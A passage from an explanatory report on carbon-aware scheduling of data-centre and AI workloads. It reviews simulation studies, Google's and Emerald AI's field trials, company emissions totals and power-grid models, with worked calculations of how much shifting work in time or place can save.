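Vanderbauwhede's formula uses yearly averages, so it cannot show what a data centre saves by waiting a few hours for cleaner power. Researchers estimate that saving with simulations, using a record of when each computing job arrived and how long it ran (a trace) and a record of a grid's carbon intensity for every hour or half-hour. A program replays the jobs twice, first starting each one as soon as it arrives and then following a scheduling rule. The saving is the difference in emissions between the two runs. The simulations below leave out embodied emissions, so the savings would be a smaller share of a data centre's total emissions.

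### A scheduling rule, step by step

A rule for shifting jobs in time needs each job's running time and deadline, and a forecast of how clean the grid will be until then. Suppose a job draws 100 kW for three hours, arrives at 6 am and has to finish by 2 pm. The forecast is as follows.

| Hour starting | 6 am | 7 am | 8 am | 9 am | 10 am | 11 am | 12 noon | 1 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
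| Forecast, g per kWh | 400 | 350 | 250 | 200 | 300 | 250 | 150 | 200 |

If the job starts at once, it emits 100 kg. If it can pause, the scheduler picks the three cleanest hours before the deadline, which start at 9 am, noon and 1 pm, and the job emits 55 kg, or 45% less. If the job has to run without a break, the scheduler picks the cleanest block of three consecutive hours, from 11 am to 2 pm, and the job emits 60 kg, or 40% less.

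The saving depends heavily on the deadline and the forecast. With a deadline of 10 am, the scheduler can choose among only four hours, and the saving drops to 20%. If clouds arrive unexpectedly and the actual carbon intensity at noon is 300 g, the job that pauses emits 70 kg and saves 30%.

One rule for spatial shifting is to send work each hour to the cleanest grid that is close enough for users not to notice much delay.

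### Waiting for cleaner hours

In *Let's Wait Awhile*, Wiesner, Behnke and colleagues (2021) tested shifting jobs in time on four grids, using half-hourly data for 2020. Public traces do not record how long each job could have waited, so they made up two sets of jobs.

The first was a nightly half-hour job, such as a backup or a software test, that normally runs at 1 am. The scheduler could move it up to eight hours earlier or later.

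| Grid | Average g per kWh in 2020 | Saving on the nightly job |
|---|---|---|
| California | 280 | 33.7% |
| Germany | 311 | 11.2% |
| Great Britain | 212 | 7.4% |
| France | 56 | 4.1% |

California's large saving comes from solar power. An eight-hour window lets the job run after sunrise, whereas a six-hour window saves only 13.1%. French power is mostly nuclear and its carbon intensity hardly changes during the day, so waiting saves little. Carbon intensity was also 21–26% lower at weekends in the three European countries, but only 6% lower in California.

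The second set of simulations imitated an AI project in which Nvidia researchers developed a method for image-generating models. The project included 3,387 training jobs and used 325 MWh in total. Wiesner and colleagues kept the same number of jobs and total computing time. They started the jobs at random times during working hours and let each last between four hours and four days.

| When results are due | Jobs run without a break | Jobs can pause |
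|---|---|---|
| 9 am on the next working day | 2.5–6.3% | 5.7–8.5% |
| 9 am on the next Monday or Thursday | 6.1–14.4% | 13.3–18.9% |

The ranges cover the four grids. With the earlier deadline, a fifth of the jobs could not move because they already finished during working hours.

Longer jobs need longer delays to achieve the same saving. *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing* (Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Massachusetts, applied the rule with pauses to Californian data for 2020–2022. To save 25%, a one-hour job needed 15 extra hours, a 12-hour job 25, a 24-hour job 45 and a 48-hour job 85. A two-day job runs through two nights whenever it starts, so it can avoid high-carbon hours only by stopping repeatedly.

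The largest AI training runs last for weeks, and neither study covers them. Wiesner and colleagues left out such long jobs because carbon-intensity forecasts reach only a few days ahead. An operator could still pause a run every evening, but the run would take much longer and expensive chips would sit idle.

### Moving work to cleaner grids

Spatial shifting generally has much more potential than temporal shifting, according to *CarbonEdge* (2025), a study of computing at small sites close to users. Spatial shifting also suits requests that need an immediate answer, because a request can reach another region in a fraction of a second.

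Hanafy and colleagues tested shifting work between locations with a small web service running in Google's ten North American cloud regions and a client in Nevada. Allowing 10 milliseconds of extra network delay cut emissions by 45%, because requests could go to Los Angeles. Allowing 70 milliseconds cut them by 94%, because most requests went to Ontario or Quebec, which run largely on nuclear and hydroelectric power. In a wider simulation, emissions fell by at most 43% when requests had to stay within the United States and at most 63% when they had to stay within Europe. Rules that keep data inside a country or region therefore considerably limit how much emissions can fall.

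*On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting in the Cloud* (Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues, 2024) uses carbon-intensity data from 123 regions to compare savings under ideal conditions with savings under practical limits, such as deadlines and the number of idle servers. The practical savings were far smaller, and elaborate scheduling rules gained little over simple ones. The paper also finds that the benefit of shifting will decline as grids get cleaner, because there will be fewer high-carbon hours and places to avoid.

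In *Mitigating Curtailment and Carbon Emissions through Load Migration between Data Centers*, Zheng, Chien and Suh (2020) simulated moving work from data centres on the PJM grid, which serves northern Virginia, to existing ones in California at hours when California was curtailing wind and solar output. Because the moved work would use only power that would otherwise be wasted, gas plants would not have to supply the extra load. The researchers estimated savings of 113,000 to 239,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, at no cost or even a profit, and found that the moved work could absorb up to 62% of the surplus, Utility Dive reported.

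That reduction is small compared with the growth in emissions. If data centres emit about 180 million tonnes a year and the total rises at 11.2%, the rate implied by the IEA's latest projection to 2030, emissions grow by about 20 million tonnes in a year. The upper estimate of 239,000 tonnes offsets about four days of that growth. The simulation covers one pair of grids, with data from 2015 to 2019, so it is weak evidence of how much surplus power exists elsewhere or now.

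### When moving work raises emissions

Like Vanderbauwhede's model, the simulations by Wiesner, Hanafy and their colleagues take each grid's carbon intensity as given. Lindberg, Lesieutre and Roald (2022), in *Using Geographic Load Shifting to Reduce Carbon Emissions*, instead modelled the grid itself. Their test system has 73 connection points, 158 generators and 120 power lines. They added four data centres, in a layout Vanderbauwhede later borrowed, that together draw 1,000 MW, a fifth of the total load. They simulated a year in five-minute steps.

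At each step, a program chooses the cheapest mix of generators that the power lines can carry, as a grid operator would. It then works out how much total emissions would change if demand rose by one megawatt at each data centre's location. This quantity, the locational marginal carbon emission, is written λ. Moving *s* megawatts from site A to site B for an hour should change emissions by

***s* × (λ_B − λ_A)**

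*A Guide to Reducing Carbon Emissions through Data Center Geographical Load Shifting*, an earlier paper by the same group, found that following λ reduced emissions more than following the signals researchers more commonly propose, such as average intensity.

The formula holds only for small shifts. Suppose a gas plant emitting 0.49 tonnes per megawatt-hour serves site A, while site B has a wind farm with 10 MW to spare. By the formula, moving 50 MW from A to B for an hour saves 24.5 tonnes. But the spare wind covers only 10 MW. If a coal plant emitting about 1 tonne per megawatt-hour supplies the other 40 MW, emissions rise by 40 tonnes at B and fall by 24.5 tonnes at A, a net increase of 15.5 tonnes.

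Lindberg and colleagues also found that large shifts sometimes increased emissions in their model. They added a penalty that grows with the square of the shift, which discourages large moves for small predicted gains. With the penalty at its best setting, the data centres moved less than half as much load as without it, and total emissions were lower.

### A simulation of AI requests

Most of this research predates the boom in AI services, whose users expect quick answers. *CATS* (Chen and Zong, 2026) simulated these services. It measured the time and energy that 13 AI models needed on four kinds of GPU, then simulated 600,000 requests over one day, mostly for text but also for speech, images and video. The requests came equally from four American grid regions, in California, Texas, the Washington area and Iowa, each with 65 GPUs. On average, 37% of the GPUs were busy. The simulation used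 marginal carbon intensity, updated every five minutes.

| Policy | CO2 (lb) | Against the fastest chip | Against the lowest-carbon chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run locally on the fastest chip | 251 | – | – |
| Run locally on the lowest-carbon chip | 215 | −14.7% | – |
| Delay locally | 211 | −16.1% | −1.7% |
| Move between regions | 155 | −38.4% | −27.8% |

Almost all of the 16% that delaying work appears to save comes from choosing more efficient chips. Delay itself contributed 1.7%. When Chen and Zong repeated the test with identical chips everywhere, delay saved about 2% and moving work between locations saved 27.5%.

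The savings made the service slower. With spatial shifting, the average request took 136 seconds from arrival to completion, up from 9 seconds under the fastest-chip policy, because so many requests queued in the cleanest region. Temporal shifting made 3.3% of requests miss their time limits. Nearly all of those were non-postponed requests that postponed ones had overtaken in the queue.

### Why the savings range from 2% to 94%

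These results measure different things, as the table shows.

| Work | Saving | Compared with | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests from Nevada (Hanafy and colleagues) | 94% | Answering every request in Nevada | Unlimited |
| AI requests moved between regions (Chen and Zong) | 28–38% | Lowest-carbon or fastest local chip | 63% of GPUs idle on average |
| Training jobs delayed up to 24 hours in California (Hanafy and colleagues) | 25% | Starting at once | Unlimited |
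| Training jobs due the next working day (Wiesner and colleagues) | 2.5–8.5% | Starting at once | Unlimited |
| AI requests delayed (Chen and Zong) | 1.7–16% | Lowest-carbon or fastest local chip | 63% of GPUs idle on average |

The reported saving can vary several-fold depending on the baseline. *Carbon-Aware Temporal Data Transfer Scheduling Across Cloud Datacenters* (Rodrigues, Goldverg and Kosar, 2025) reports that its method for timing data transfers cuts emissions by up to 66% against the worst case and by up to 15% against other scheduling methods. If both figures applied to the same transfers, the worst schedule would emit 100 units, the other methods 40 and the new one 34. Switching to the new method would then save 66 units for an operator using the worst schedule, but only 6 for one already using another scheduling method.

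Shifting work requires spare capacity, as in Vanderbauwhede's calculation, where sites running at 83% load limited the saving to about 5%. In Wiesner's AI project, delaying jobs raised the peak number running at once from 45 to 64, so the project would have needed 42% more servers at its busiest moment. Hanafy and colleagues simulated clusters with a fixed number of servers and also found that savings shrink as the cluster fills up.

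Simulations can also overstate savings by assuming forecasts are too accurate. Hanafy and colleagues assume that the scheduler knows future carbon intensity perfectly. Wiesner and colleagues added random forecast errors of 5%, which cut the saving for nightly jobs in Germany by more than two percentage points. The real reduction could be larger, because their errors were independent from one half-hour to the next, whereas a wrong weather forecast stays wrong for hours.

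Every result also depends on whether the study uses average or marginal carbon intensity. Wiesner and Hanafy use averages, as does Google's live scheduling system. Wiesner's team considered marginal figures too uncertain to act on, because nobody can directly observe which power plant responds to an extra load.

Finally, the jobs studied may be unrepresentative. *Shaved Ice* (2025), a study of how cloud customers reserve computing capacity, points out that most research on delaying work relies on simulations or on unusually flexible batch jobs.

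### Everyone moving at once

Most simulations assume that one user shifts work while everybody else does not. If many users follow the same forecast, they all choose the same hours and places. Computer scientists call this a stampede or thundering herd.

Hanafy and colleagues simulated 158,000 training jobs from two months of records at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, as if they had run in California. Some jobs could use up to eight servers when electricity was cleaner, to finish sooner.

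| Rule | Emissions saved | Peak demand for servers | Energy bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait up to 24 hours | 25.4% | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Spread over more servers, no waiting | 6.7% | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Both | 28.7% | 4.7 times | 2.4 times |

The bill rises because utilities charge large customers for their highest power draw in the month as well as for the energy they use. The peaks also appear where there is little to gain, as in Quebec, where the grid is consistently clean and using both methods saved 2% but raised the peak 3.6-fold.

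If an operator had to buy servers for the new peak, the rule could add more emissions than it saved. The AI server in Vanderbauwhede's paper causes 15 tonnes of operating emissions a year on the average American grid, so a 25.4% saving would avoid 3.8 tonnes. Serving a peak 3.5 times as high would take 2.5 extra servers for each existing one, and their embodied emissions would be about 5.3 tonnes a year, before counting the power they use when idle. An operator with many idle servers would need to buy fewer, and one that bought none would save less.

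Moving work between places also creates high peaks in demand. In the North American simulation, peak demand at the cleanest sites tripled when users accepted 20 milliseconds of extra delay and rose tenfold at 70 milliseconds. A cloud company could not build enough capacity for those peaks, so it would have to turn most of the work away.

Shifting only some of the work reduces the crowding and keeps most of the carbon saving. When only jobs longer than an hour waited for clean power, the peak fell by 40% while 85% of the saving remained, because short jobs are numerous but use little energy. Moving web requests only when the other grid was at least 100 g cleaner kept 90% of the saving and lowered the peak in Ontario.

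### Cleaner work that uses more electricity

Shifting can also increase electricity use. Hanafy, Bostandoost and colleagues (2023), in *The War of the Efficiencies*, separated energy efficiency, the work done per kilowatt-hour, from carbon efficiency, the work done per gram of emissions:

**carbon efficiency = energy efficiency / carbon intensity**

When a grid's carbon intensity varies, an operator can waste some electricity and still cut emissions by running work when the intensity is lower. Energy efficiency and carbon efficiency would improve equally only if the intensity stayed constant.

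Pausing a job uses extra energy because the computer must save its working state and load it again later. *The War of the Efficiencies* assumes that saving and loading take 5 to 15 minutes each. In the example at the start of this section, pausing saved 5 kg compared with the best uninterrupted schedule. If saving and loading took 10 minutes each, at full power and an intensity of 250 g, they would add about 8 kg, and the pause would not be worthwhile. At 5 minutes each, they would add about 4 kg, and the pause would still give a small saving.

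Running a job on more servers during clean hours uses more electricity, because the servers spend time coordinating and ten of them do less than ten times the work of one. The study simulated 24-hour jobs in Ontario that had to finish on time. For a job that spreads well over many servers, emissions fell by 40% and electricity use rose by 18%. For a job that spreads less well, emissions fell by a quarter and electricity use rose by at least a third.

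These methods are therefore counterproductive for holding data centres' electricity use flat. They can still cut emissions if the carbon intensity falls by more than *x* / (1 + *x*) when electricity use rises by a share *x*. This threshold is 15% for an 18% rise and 25% for a rise of a third.

Most scheduling studies, like Vanderbauwhede's scenarios, leave out the energy used to move data. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that a transfer passes through equipment on several grids, and that the sender doesn't control most of this equipment. If the network's carbon intensity is midway between the US average of 369 g per kWh and the UK average of 211 g, moving work from the United States to the United Kingdom saves emissions as long as the transfer uses less than about 54% as much energy as the computing. A short text prompt should easily meet that condition, but a quick job on an enormous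 dataset may not.

### Which AI work can wait

Training, data analysis, backups and other batch jobs can wait, while live answers generally cannot. Hanafy and colleagues put batch jobs without strict deadlines at 40–60% of cloud computing demand. Wiesner and colleagues cite a finding that regularly scheduled jobs made up 60% of the processing on large Microsoft clusters. Operators know about such jobs in advance, so they can run them earlier as well as later. The share that can wait is even higher for data transfers. Rodrigues and colleagues cite a figure of 91% for the Chinese company Baidu, mostly copies of data sent to other sites.

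The flexible share is probably lower for AI, because inference already uses more energy than training, according to the IEA. Some inference requests can wait too, but not for long. In Chen and Zong's simulation, text requests had limits of two to three and a half minutes, and only video could wait three hours. Video made up 1% of the requests but used about 22% of the energy, by their measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip. Delaying work still saved only about 2%, partly because the scheduler, to protect other users, limited how much work it postponed at once. AI agents that work overnight without supervision might increase the flexible share, but none of these simulations includes them.

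Multiplying the flexible share of work by the saving on that work gives a rough total for temporal shifting. If 40–60% of work is flexible and saves the 5.7–8.5% that Wiesner found for training jobs that can pause until the next working day, a data centre would cut its operating emissions by 2.3–5.1%. At growth of 11.2% a year, that would offset two and a half to six months of growth. Using the 25.4% saving that Hanafy and colleagues found for California raises the cut to 10–15% and the offset to 12 to 18 months, but only with a very variable grid, perfect forecasts and 3.5 times the usual peak number of servers.

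## What deployed systems and field trials have achieved

Simulated savings depend on what researchers assume about forecasts, spare servers and how long users will wait. Companies that run data centres have to deal with all three in practice, and a few have published measurements. Google measured how much power use it could move out of high-carbon hours. Later trials instead measured how quickly and how far AI chips can cut their power draw when the grid is short of electricity.

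### Google's hourly limits

*Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a temporal-shifting system that Google runs across its whole fleet. The system delays work that only has to finish within 24 hours, such as processing videos, tidying stored data and some machine learning. It does not delay Search, Maps, YouTube or cloud customers' virtual machines.

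Google cannot predict which jobs will arrive tomorrow, but it can predict fairly well how much computing they will need in total. The system therefore sets no start times for individual jobs. It limits how much computing each cluster, a group of many thousands of machines that share one scheduler, may use in each hour. It works out the next day's limits in four steps:

1. It collects a forecast of the average carbon intensity of each local grid, hour by hour. The average error ranges from 0.4% to 26%, depending on the grid and how far ahead the forecast reaches.
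2. It forecasts each cluster's demand, by the hour for work that cannot wait and as a daily total for work that can.
3. It converts computing into power, using models that it retrains every day.
4. It picks the limits that minimise a weighted sum of emissions and peak power, while leaving room for the whole day's flexible work.

Suppose a cluster needs 60 units of computing an hour for urgent work and 480 units a day for flexible work. If the flexible work runs evenly, it takes 20 units an hour, and the hourly total is always 80. If the grid is dirtiest for eight hours, the system might allow 10 units of flexible work in each of those hours and 25 in each of the other sixteen. This limits the cluster to 70 units an hour in the dirty hours and 85 in the rest, while the day's total stays the same. The scheduler queues any flexible job that would exceed the limit.

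Google's actual limits are looser than this because it wants flexible work to run short of capacity on no more than about one day a month. It sets each day's total at a level that demand should exceed only 3% of the time. If demand comes close to the limit two days in a row, the system stops adjusting that cluster for a week.

The effect differs a lot between clusters. Radovanović and colleagues give three examples from one campus on one day. In the first cluster, the system halved the flexible work during the hours of highest carbon intensity, and power fell by 8% for six hours. Demand in the second was harder to predict, so the safety margin was larger and the 8% drop lasted only three hours. The third had little flexible work, and its power hardly changed. On any given day, about a tenth of clusters are too full to adjust or have too little data.

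To measure the average effect, the team ran a randomised experiment for two months from 12 February 2021. Each day, every cluster had a 50% chance of operating under the carbon-aware limits and otherwise ran as usual. At the campus whose results they published, the limits lowered average power by 1–2% during the highest-carbon hours. The experiment gives stronger evidence than a simulation because it compares the same clusters, serving real users, on randomly assigned days.

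Radovanović and colleagues did not estimate the resulting emissions saving. They argued that multiplying the change in power by carbon intensity would not necessarily give the right answer, and left the question to later research. But if power fell by at most 2% in any hour, emissions cannot have fallen by more than 2%, and the true saving must be much smaller because the delayed work still ran later in the day.

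As a rough estimate, a 2% drop in power that lasts six hours moves 0.5% of the day's electricity use. If the grid's carbon intensity averages 500 g per kilowatt-hour during those hours, 300 g during the hours the work moves to, and 400 g over the whole day, emissions fall by 0.25%. At 11.2% growth a year, that offsets about nine days of growth. The same calculation for the best of the three example clusters gives a 1% cut, which offsets about five weeks of growth.

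This is far below the 2.3–5.1% that the simulations suggested for a data centre with 40–60% flexible work. One reason is that Google also tries to limit power peaks, since minimising only emissions could require more machines. When the team allowed deeper and longer cuts, the adjusted clusters did slightly less flexible work over the day, partly because some jobs moved to other clusters. The team could not tell whether those moves raised or lowered emissions.

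The experiment also predates the boom in AI services, and the system estimates power from the use of ordinary processors. Google planned to add spatial shifting, which the team expected to increase the benefit. Few other operators seem to have got this far. A US Department of Energy report found no American data centre apart from Google's that adjusted its operation to grid conditions, according to Canary Media's *Google's new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

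### Trials with AI chips

Emerald AI, an American startup, makes software called Conductor that lowers the power use of a group of GPUs when a utility asks. It can cap the power of each chip, pause jobs, or give a job fewer chips. The company and its partners have tested it in three places.

| Trial | Chips | Power cut | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 Nvidia A100 | 25% for 3 hours | All jobs within agreed limits, which allowed some to run at half speed |
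| London, December 2025 | 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 30% within 40 seconds; 40% in about a minute; 10% for 10 hours | Top-priority jobs at 98.8% of normal performance in the 10-hour test |
| Virginia to Illinois | 80 Nvidia H100 at each site | Virginia chips capped at 375 W for 3 hours | Answers in Virginia started about 30 milliseconds later |

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a commercial Oracle data centre in Phoenix. Two local utilities required the cluster to cut its power by a quarter during peak demand on their grids, ramp down and up over 15 minutes, and avoid a surge afterwards. It met these requirements for one utility on 1 May and for the other on 3 May. Over the whole trial, the team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs and met the power target in every experiment.

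The jobs fell into four tiers. The strictest allowed no slowdown, while the others allowed a job to lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of its average speed over three to six hours. Although many jobs ran more slowly than usual, a claim that none broke its service agreement means only that each stayed within its tier's limit.

How much power a data centre can cut depends as much on its mix of jobs as on the software. In the four mixes the team tested, from 0 to 44% of the servers ran work that could not be slowed down. A data centre that mostly answers live requests could cut less. The team had also measured beforehand how each job responds to lower power, which an operator can't do for every job that customers submit.

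The Phoenix figures cover only the GPUs, and chips use less than half of an AI data centre's power. If the rest of the site's power use had stayed the same, a 25% cut in GPU power would have lowered the site's total by less than 13%. Cooling power should fall somewhat as the chips produce less heat, so the site's actual reduction was probably between those two percentages.

The London trial was more demanding in some ways. For *Power-Flexible AI Factories*, Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius (2026) ran a 130-kilowatt cluster for five days without telling the software which jobs would arrive or when. EPRI is a research institute for the electricity industry, National Grid owns much of Britain's transmission network, and Nebius operates the data centre. The grid partners sent 22 requests to adjust power use, some without warning. One replayed the jump in demand when British viewers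 put their kettles on after a football match in 2021, and another the sudden loss of two power plants after a lightning strike in 2019. The requests contained more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of such projects, lists these targets as more than 200 events, which overstates how often the grid partners called on the cluster.

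The London team also had the cluster follow a carbon-intensity signal that changed every five minutes. The cluster drew less power when the grid was dirtier and more when it was cleaner. They published no figure for the emissions this saved.

None of the London jobs answered live users, but the Virginia trial, described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), tested that kind of work. The researchers ran the same language model at two Oracle sites, in Ashburn and Chicago, and sent both a steady stream of artificial requests. When they capped the chips in Ashburn, load-balancing software sent about 10% of the requests to Chicago instead. Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kW, about 5% of the 60 kW cluster, and the site had to use extra GPUs. Moving live requests is therefore technically possible, but it needs idle chips at the receiving site, as in the simulations.

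All of these clusters are small, and the software's sellers wrote most of the reports. Nvidia and National Grid's investment arm are both shareholders in Emerald AI, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*. The power readings are less open to doubt, at least in London, where Nebius supplied its own meter data to check them. A better test will come from Aurora, a 96-megawatt site in Virginia that Nvidia will run and that was due to open in late 2026. It is about 740 times the size of the London cluster, and its operators will have to coordinate cooling and power delivery as well as computing.

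### From trials to contracts

Electricity companies have started to write this flexibility into contracts. Terrell (2026), Google's head of advanced energy, announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that the company's long-term agreements with five American utilities now include 1 GW of demand flexibility. Google provides it by limiting or postponing machine-learning work. Terrell adds that each data centre can provide only limited flexibility and that it will be available only at certain locations.

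OpenAI has one of the largest agreements for a single site. Its planned site in Georgia will need about 3,200 MW, and the company has agreed to give up as much as 1,000 MW of that when demand is high, according to Georgia Power (2026), the utility that will supply it. The staff of the state regulator approved the 25-year contract in August, as The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) reported. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* extended the idea to the company's future American campuses. These are promises about sites that do not yet exist, so they have not yet added any measured results to those from the trials.

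Operators can also use batteries instead of changing their computing workloads. In one project in the review, Microsoft lets the Irish grid draw on its data centres' backup batteries.

Verification is a weak point in all of these arrangements. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that grid planners will not grant a connection based on flexibility they cannot check, and that operators lack the data to prove how a site will behave. Until operators can do so, a planner has to assume that a 3,200 MW site may draw its full load when the grid is most strained.

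### Why a cut at peak hours is not a cut in emissions

A utility has to build enough power plants and lines for its few busiest hours. A data centre that uses less electricity in those hours can reduce how much the utility has to build, and may get its own connection sooner, but its total electricity use hardly changes. Colangelo and colleagues discuss cuts of about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. These would save at most about 0.6% of the data centre's yearly electricity, and less in practice because it would run most of the postponed jobs later.

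The effect on emissions depends on when the postponed jobs run. If the utility called on the full 1,000 MW at the Georgia site for 200 hours a year, the site would postpone 200 GWh of electricity use, or 0.7% of the 28 TWh it would use at full power all year. Running the postponed work in hours that are 100 g per kilowatt-hour cleaner would save 20,000 tonnes. That is 0.2% of the roughly 10 million tonnes the site's electricity would cause at the average American intensity of 369 g. If the later hours were 100 g dirtier, emissions would rise by 20,000 tonnes.

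A faster connection can easily outweigh this, because a site that opens a year early also starts emitting a year early. Whether flexibility lowers the emissions of a whole grid depends on which plants the utility then builds or runs, and estimating that requires power-grid models.

### The companies' own totals

Companies' annual reports cover their whole business, so they show how electricity use and emissions have changed with every measure in place. They give two figures for emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based figure uses the average emissions intensity of the local grid, and the market-based figure uses the intensity of the power the company has contracted to buy. The market-based figure can be zero if the company holds enough certificates from wind or solar farms. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and a company can buy it separately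 from the electricity.

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives both figures for six financial years, each ending in June.

| Financial year | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based emissions from energy (million tonnes) | Market-based emissions from energy (million tonnes) | Total emissions, market-based (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
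| 2021 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 18.2 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 17.2 |
| 2023 | 23.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 17.7 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 16.7 |
| 2025 | 37.0 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 21.1 |

The total includes suppliers' emissions and those from using Microsoft's products, so it is much larger than the energy columns.

Microsoft's electricity use grew by 28% a year over the five years. Its location-based emissions grew more slowly, by about 23% a year, because the average carbon intensity of the grids it uses fell from about 400 g to 325 g per kilowatt-hour, or 4% a year. Intensity would have had to fall by 22% a year to keep these emissions flat.

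Microsoft's market-based emissions followed a different trend from its location-based emissions until 2024, when they were less than 3% as large. They then rose tenfold in a single year, while location-based emissions rose by 21%. The main cause of the tenfold rise was that, in February 2025, Microsoft stopped buying certificates on short-term contracts that are not tied to a particular project. ESG Dive (2026) calls these certificates "non-additional" because buying them does not lead to new wind or solar farms.

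The two methods differ most in North America, where Microsoft's electricity caused 6.3 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 by the location-based method and about 1,200 tonnes by the market-based method. The location-based method gives a company no credit for a solar farm that was built only because the company signed a contract for its power. It is still the better guide to how much growth has added to emissions, because the contracted solar or wind farms may not be generating when the servers are running.

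The choice between market-based and location-based figures also changes Microsoft's total emissions and their growth rate. In the table above, which uses the market-based figure, the total rose by 27% in the 2025 financial year. The widely reported rise of 25% follows the company's own adjusted criteria. Using the location-based figure instead raises the 2025 total to about 30 million tonnes but lowers the year's growth to 15%.

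Google's data centres used 42 TWh in 2025, 38% more than in 2024 and more than double their 2022 use, according to S&P Global (2026). The carbon-free share of that electricity fell from 66% to 65%. These figures imply that electricity from sources that emit carbon rose by more than 40%, from roughly 10 TWh to 15 TWh. In the same year, Google's reported emissions from purchased electricity fell by 3%. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) puts Google's supply-chain emissions at 11.6 million tonnes, 62% above their 2019 level.

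Amazon's emissions rose by 16% in its latest report and Google's total by 18%, according to *Microsoft's AI expansion boosts carbon emissions 25% despite renewable progress* (2026), a news article. Efficiency, clean-power contracts and any scheduling together did not keep total emissions flat at Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

The effect of scheduling alone is hard to judge from these totals. Companies usually calculate location-based emissions with a yearly average for each grid, so moving a job from a dirty evening to a clean afternoon doesn't change the reported figure. Moving jobs to another grid would change it, but that effect would be mixed with those of new buildings, growth and cleaner grids. Company totals also include sites the company doesn't control. S&P Global (2026) found in another analysis that only about 43% of Microsoft's electricity went to data centres it owns and runs,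 and the company is leasing more capacity from others.

Isolating the effect of scheduling would require comparing a fleet with and without it. Google's random assignment of clusters could provide such a comparison, but Google published the average result for a single campus, and no operator has published a fleet-wide comparison. If the estimated 0.25% saving held across Google's data centres in 2025, it would come to roughly 36,000 tonnes, at the location-based intensity of 345 g per kWh that the company reported for 2024. Those data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, which would add about 4 million tonnes at the same intensity. Shifting work within the day would therefore have offset less than 1% of that increase.

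## What power-grid models say about siting and flexible demand

When a data centre moves work to another hour or place, some power plants produce more and others less. Over several years, the shift may also change which plants utilities build or close. Most scheduling simulations leave out both responses. Power-grid models calculate them, and for some regions they predict higher emissions where a scheduler would report a saving.

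### Average and marginal carbon intensity

Suppose a grid has to supply 10 GW one evening and 10 GW the next midday, when solar farms are producing.

| | Evening | Midday |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-free power | 2 GW | 6 GW |
| Gas power, at 490 g per kWh | 8 GW | 4 GW |
| Average carbon intensity | 392 g | 196 g |
| Marginal carbon intensity | 490 g | 490 g |

A data centre delays 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of work from the evening to midday. The solar farms are already producing all they can, so gas plants generate 100 MWh less in the evening and 100 MWh more at midday, and total emissions stay the same. Emissions from the work would appear to halve, from 39.2 to 19.6 tonnes, if calculated from the grid's average emissions per MWh at each time. If a coal plant emitting 1 tonne per MWh supplied the extra midday power instead of gas, total emissions would rise by 51 tonnes.

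Delaying work until midday saves carbon if the grid operator is curtailing solar output then, but only until that surplus runs out. If 100 MWh of work is delayed and the surplus is 30 MWh, the first 30 MWh of work saves 14.7 tonnes and the other 70 MWh saves nothing.

Most grids have little surplus wind and solar power, because operators curtail only a few per cent of the output. On a grid that gets 30% of its power from wind and sun and curtails 3% of their output, the surplus is just under 1% of total supply. The surplus is also limited to a small number of hours, when a data centre may not have enough idle servers to use it. A site that normally runs at 80% of its capacity can raise its power use by at most a quarter. If the grid has a surplus in 10% of all hours, the site can get at most 2.5% of its yearly electricity from the surplus. Using that electricity in place of gas power would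 cut the site's emissions by about 3.3%, assuming its power otherwise has the average American carbon intensity. That would offset less than four months of growth at 11.2% a year.

The surplus can change in the long run, though. If many customers use more power at midday, the midday price rises and investors have a reason to build more solar farms. Extra demand at night can likewise make an old coal plant worth keeping. Lindberg and colleagues' simulation could not include these effects because it kept the same 158 generators throughout. Capacity expansion models can, because they also calculate which plants to build and close at the lowest cost.

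Most of these models move work to wherever it lowers the cost of electricity, not its emissions. Lowering cost often lowers emissions too, since wind and solar farms have no fuel to pay for, but coal power can also be cheap. When Mazumder and Sang (2026) tested flexible data centres on a model grid with 2,000 connection points, the work moved to low-price hours, which were typically hours of high renewable output.

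### Lower costs and sometimes higher emissions

*Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025), an MIT working paper, models Texas, the Mid-Atlantic states and the western United States in 2030, when these regions are expected to have 82% of US data-centre demand. The figures below come from the journal version, *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026), which adds tests of the assumptions.

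The GenX model calculates the cheapest mix of plants to build, close and run over a year, hour by hour. Without flexibility, data centres draw constant power. In the most flexible case, they can shift up to 20% of their demand by as much as 24 hours earlier or later.

| Region | Wind and solar share of generation | Emissions added by data-centre growth (million tonnes a year) | Total power emissions, inflexible | Total power emissions, flexible | Change |
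|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | 55 | 150 | 92 | −38.5% |
| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | 47 | 281 | 292 | +4.2% |
| West | 33% | 46 | 237 | 233 | −1.8% |

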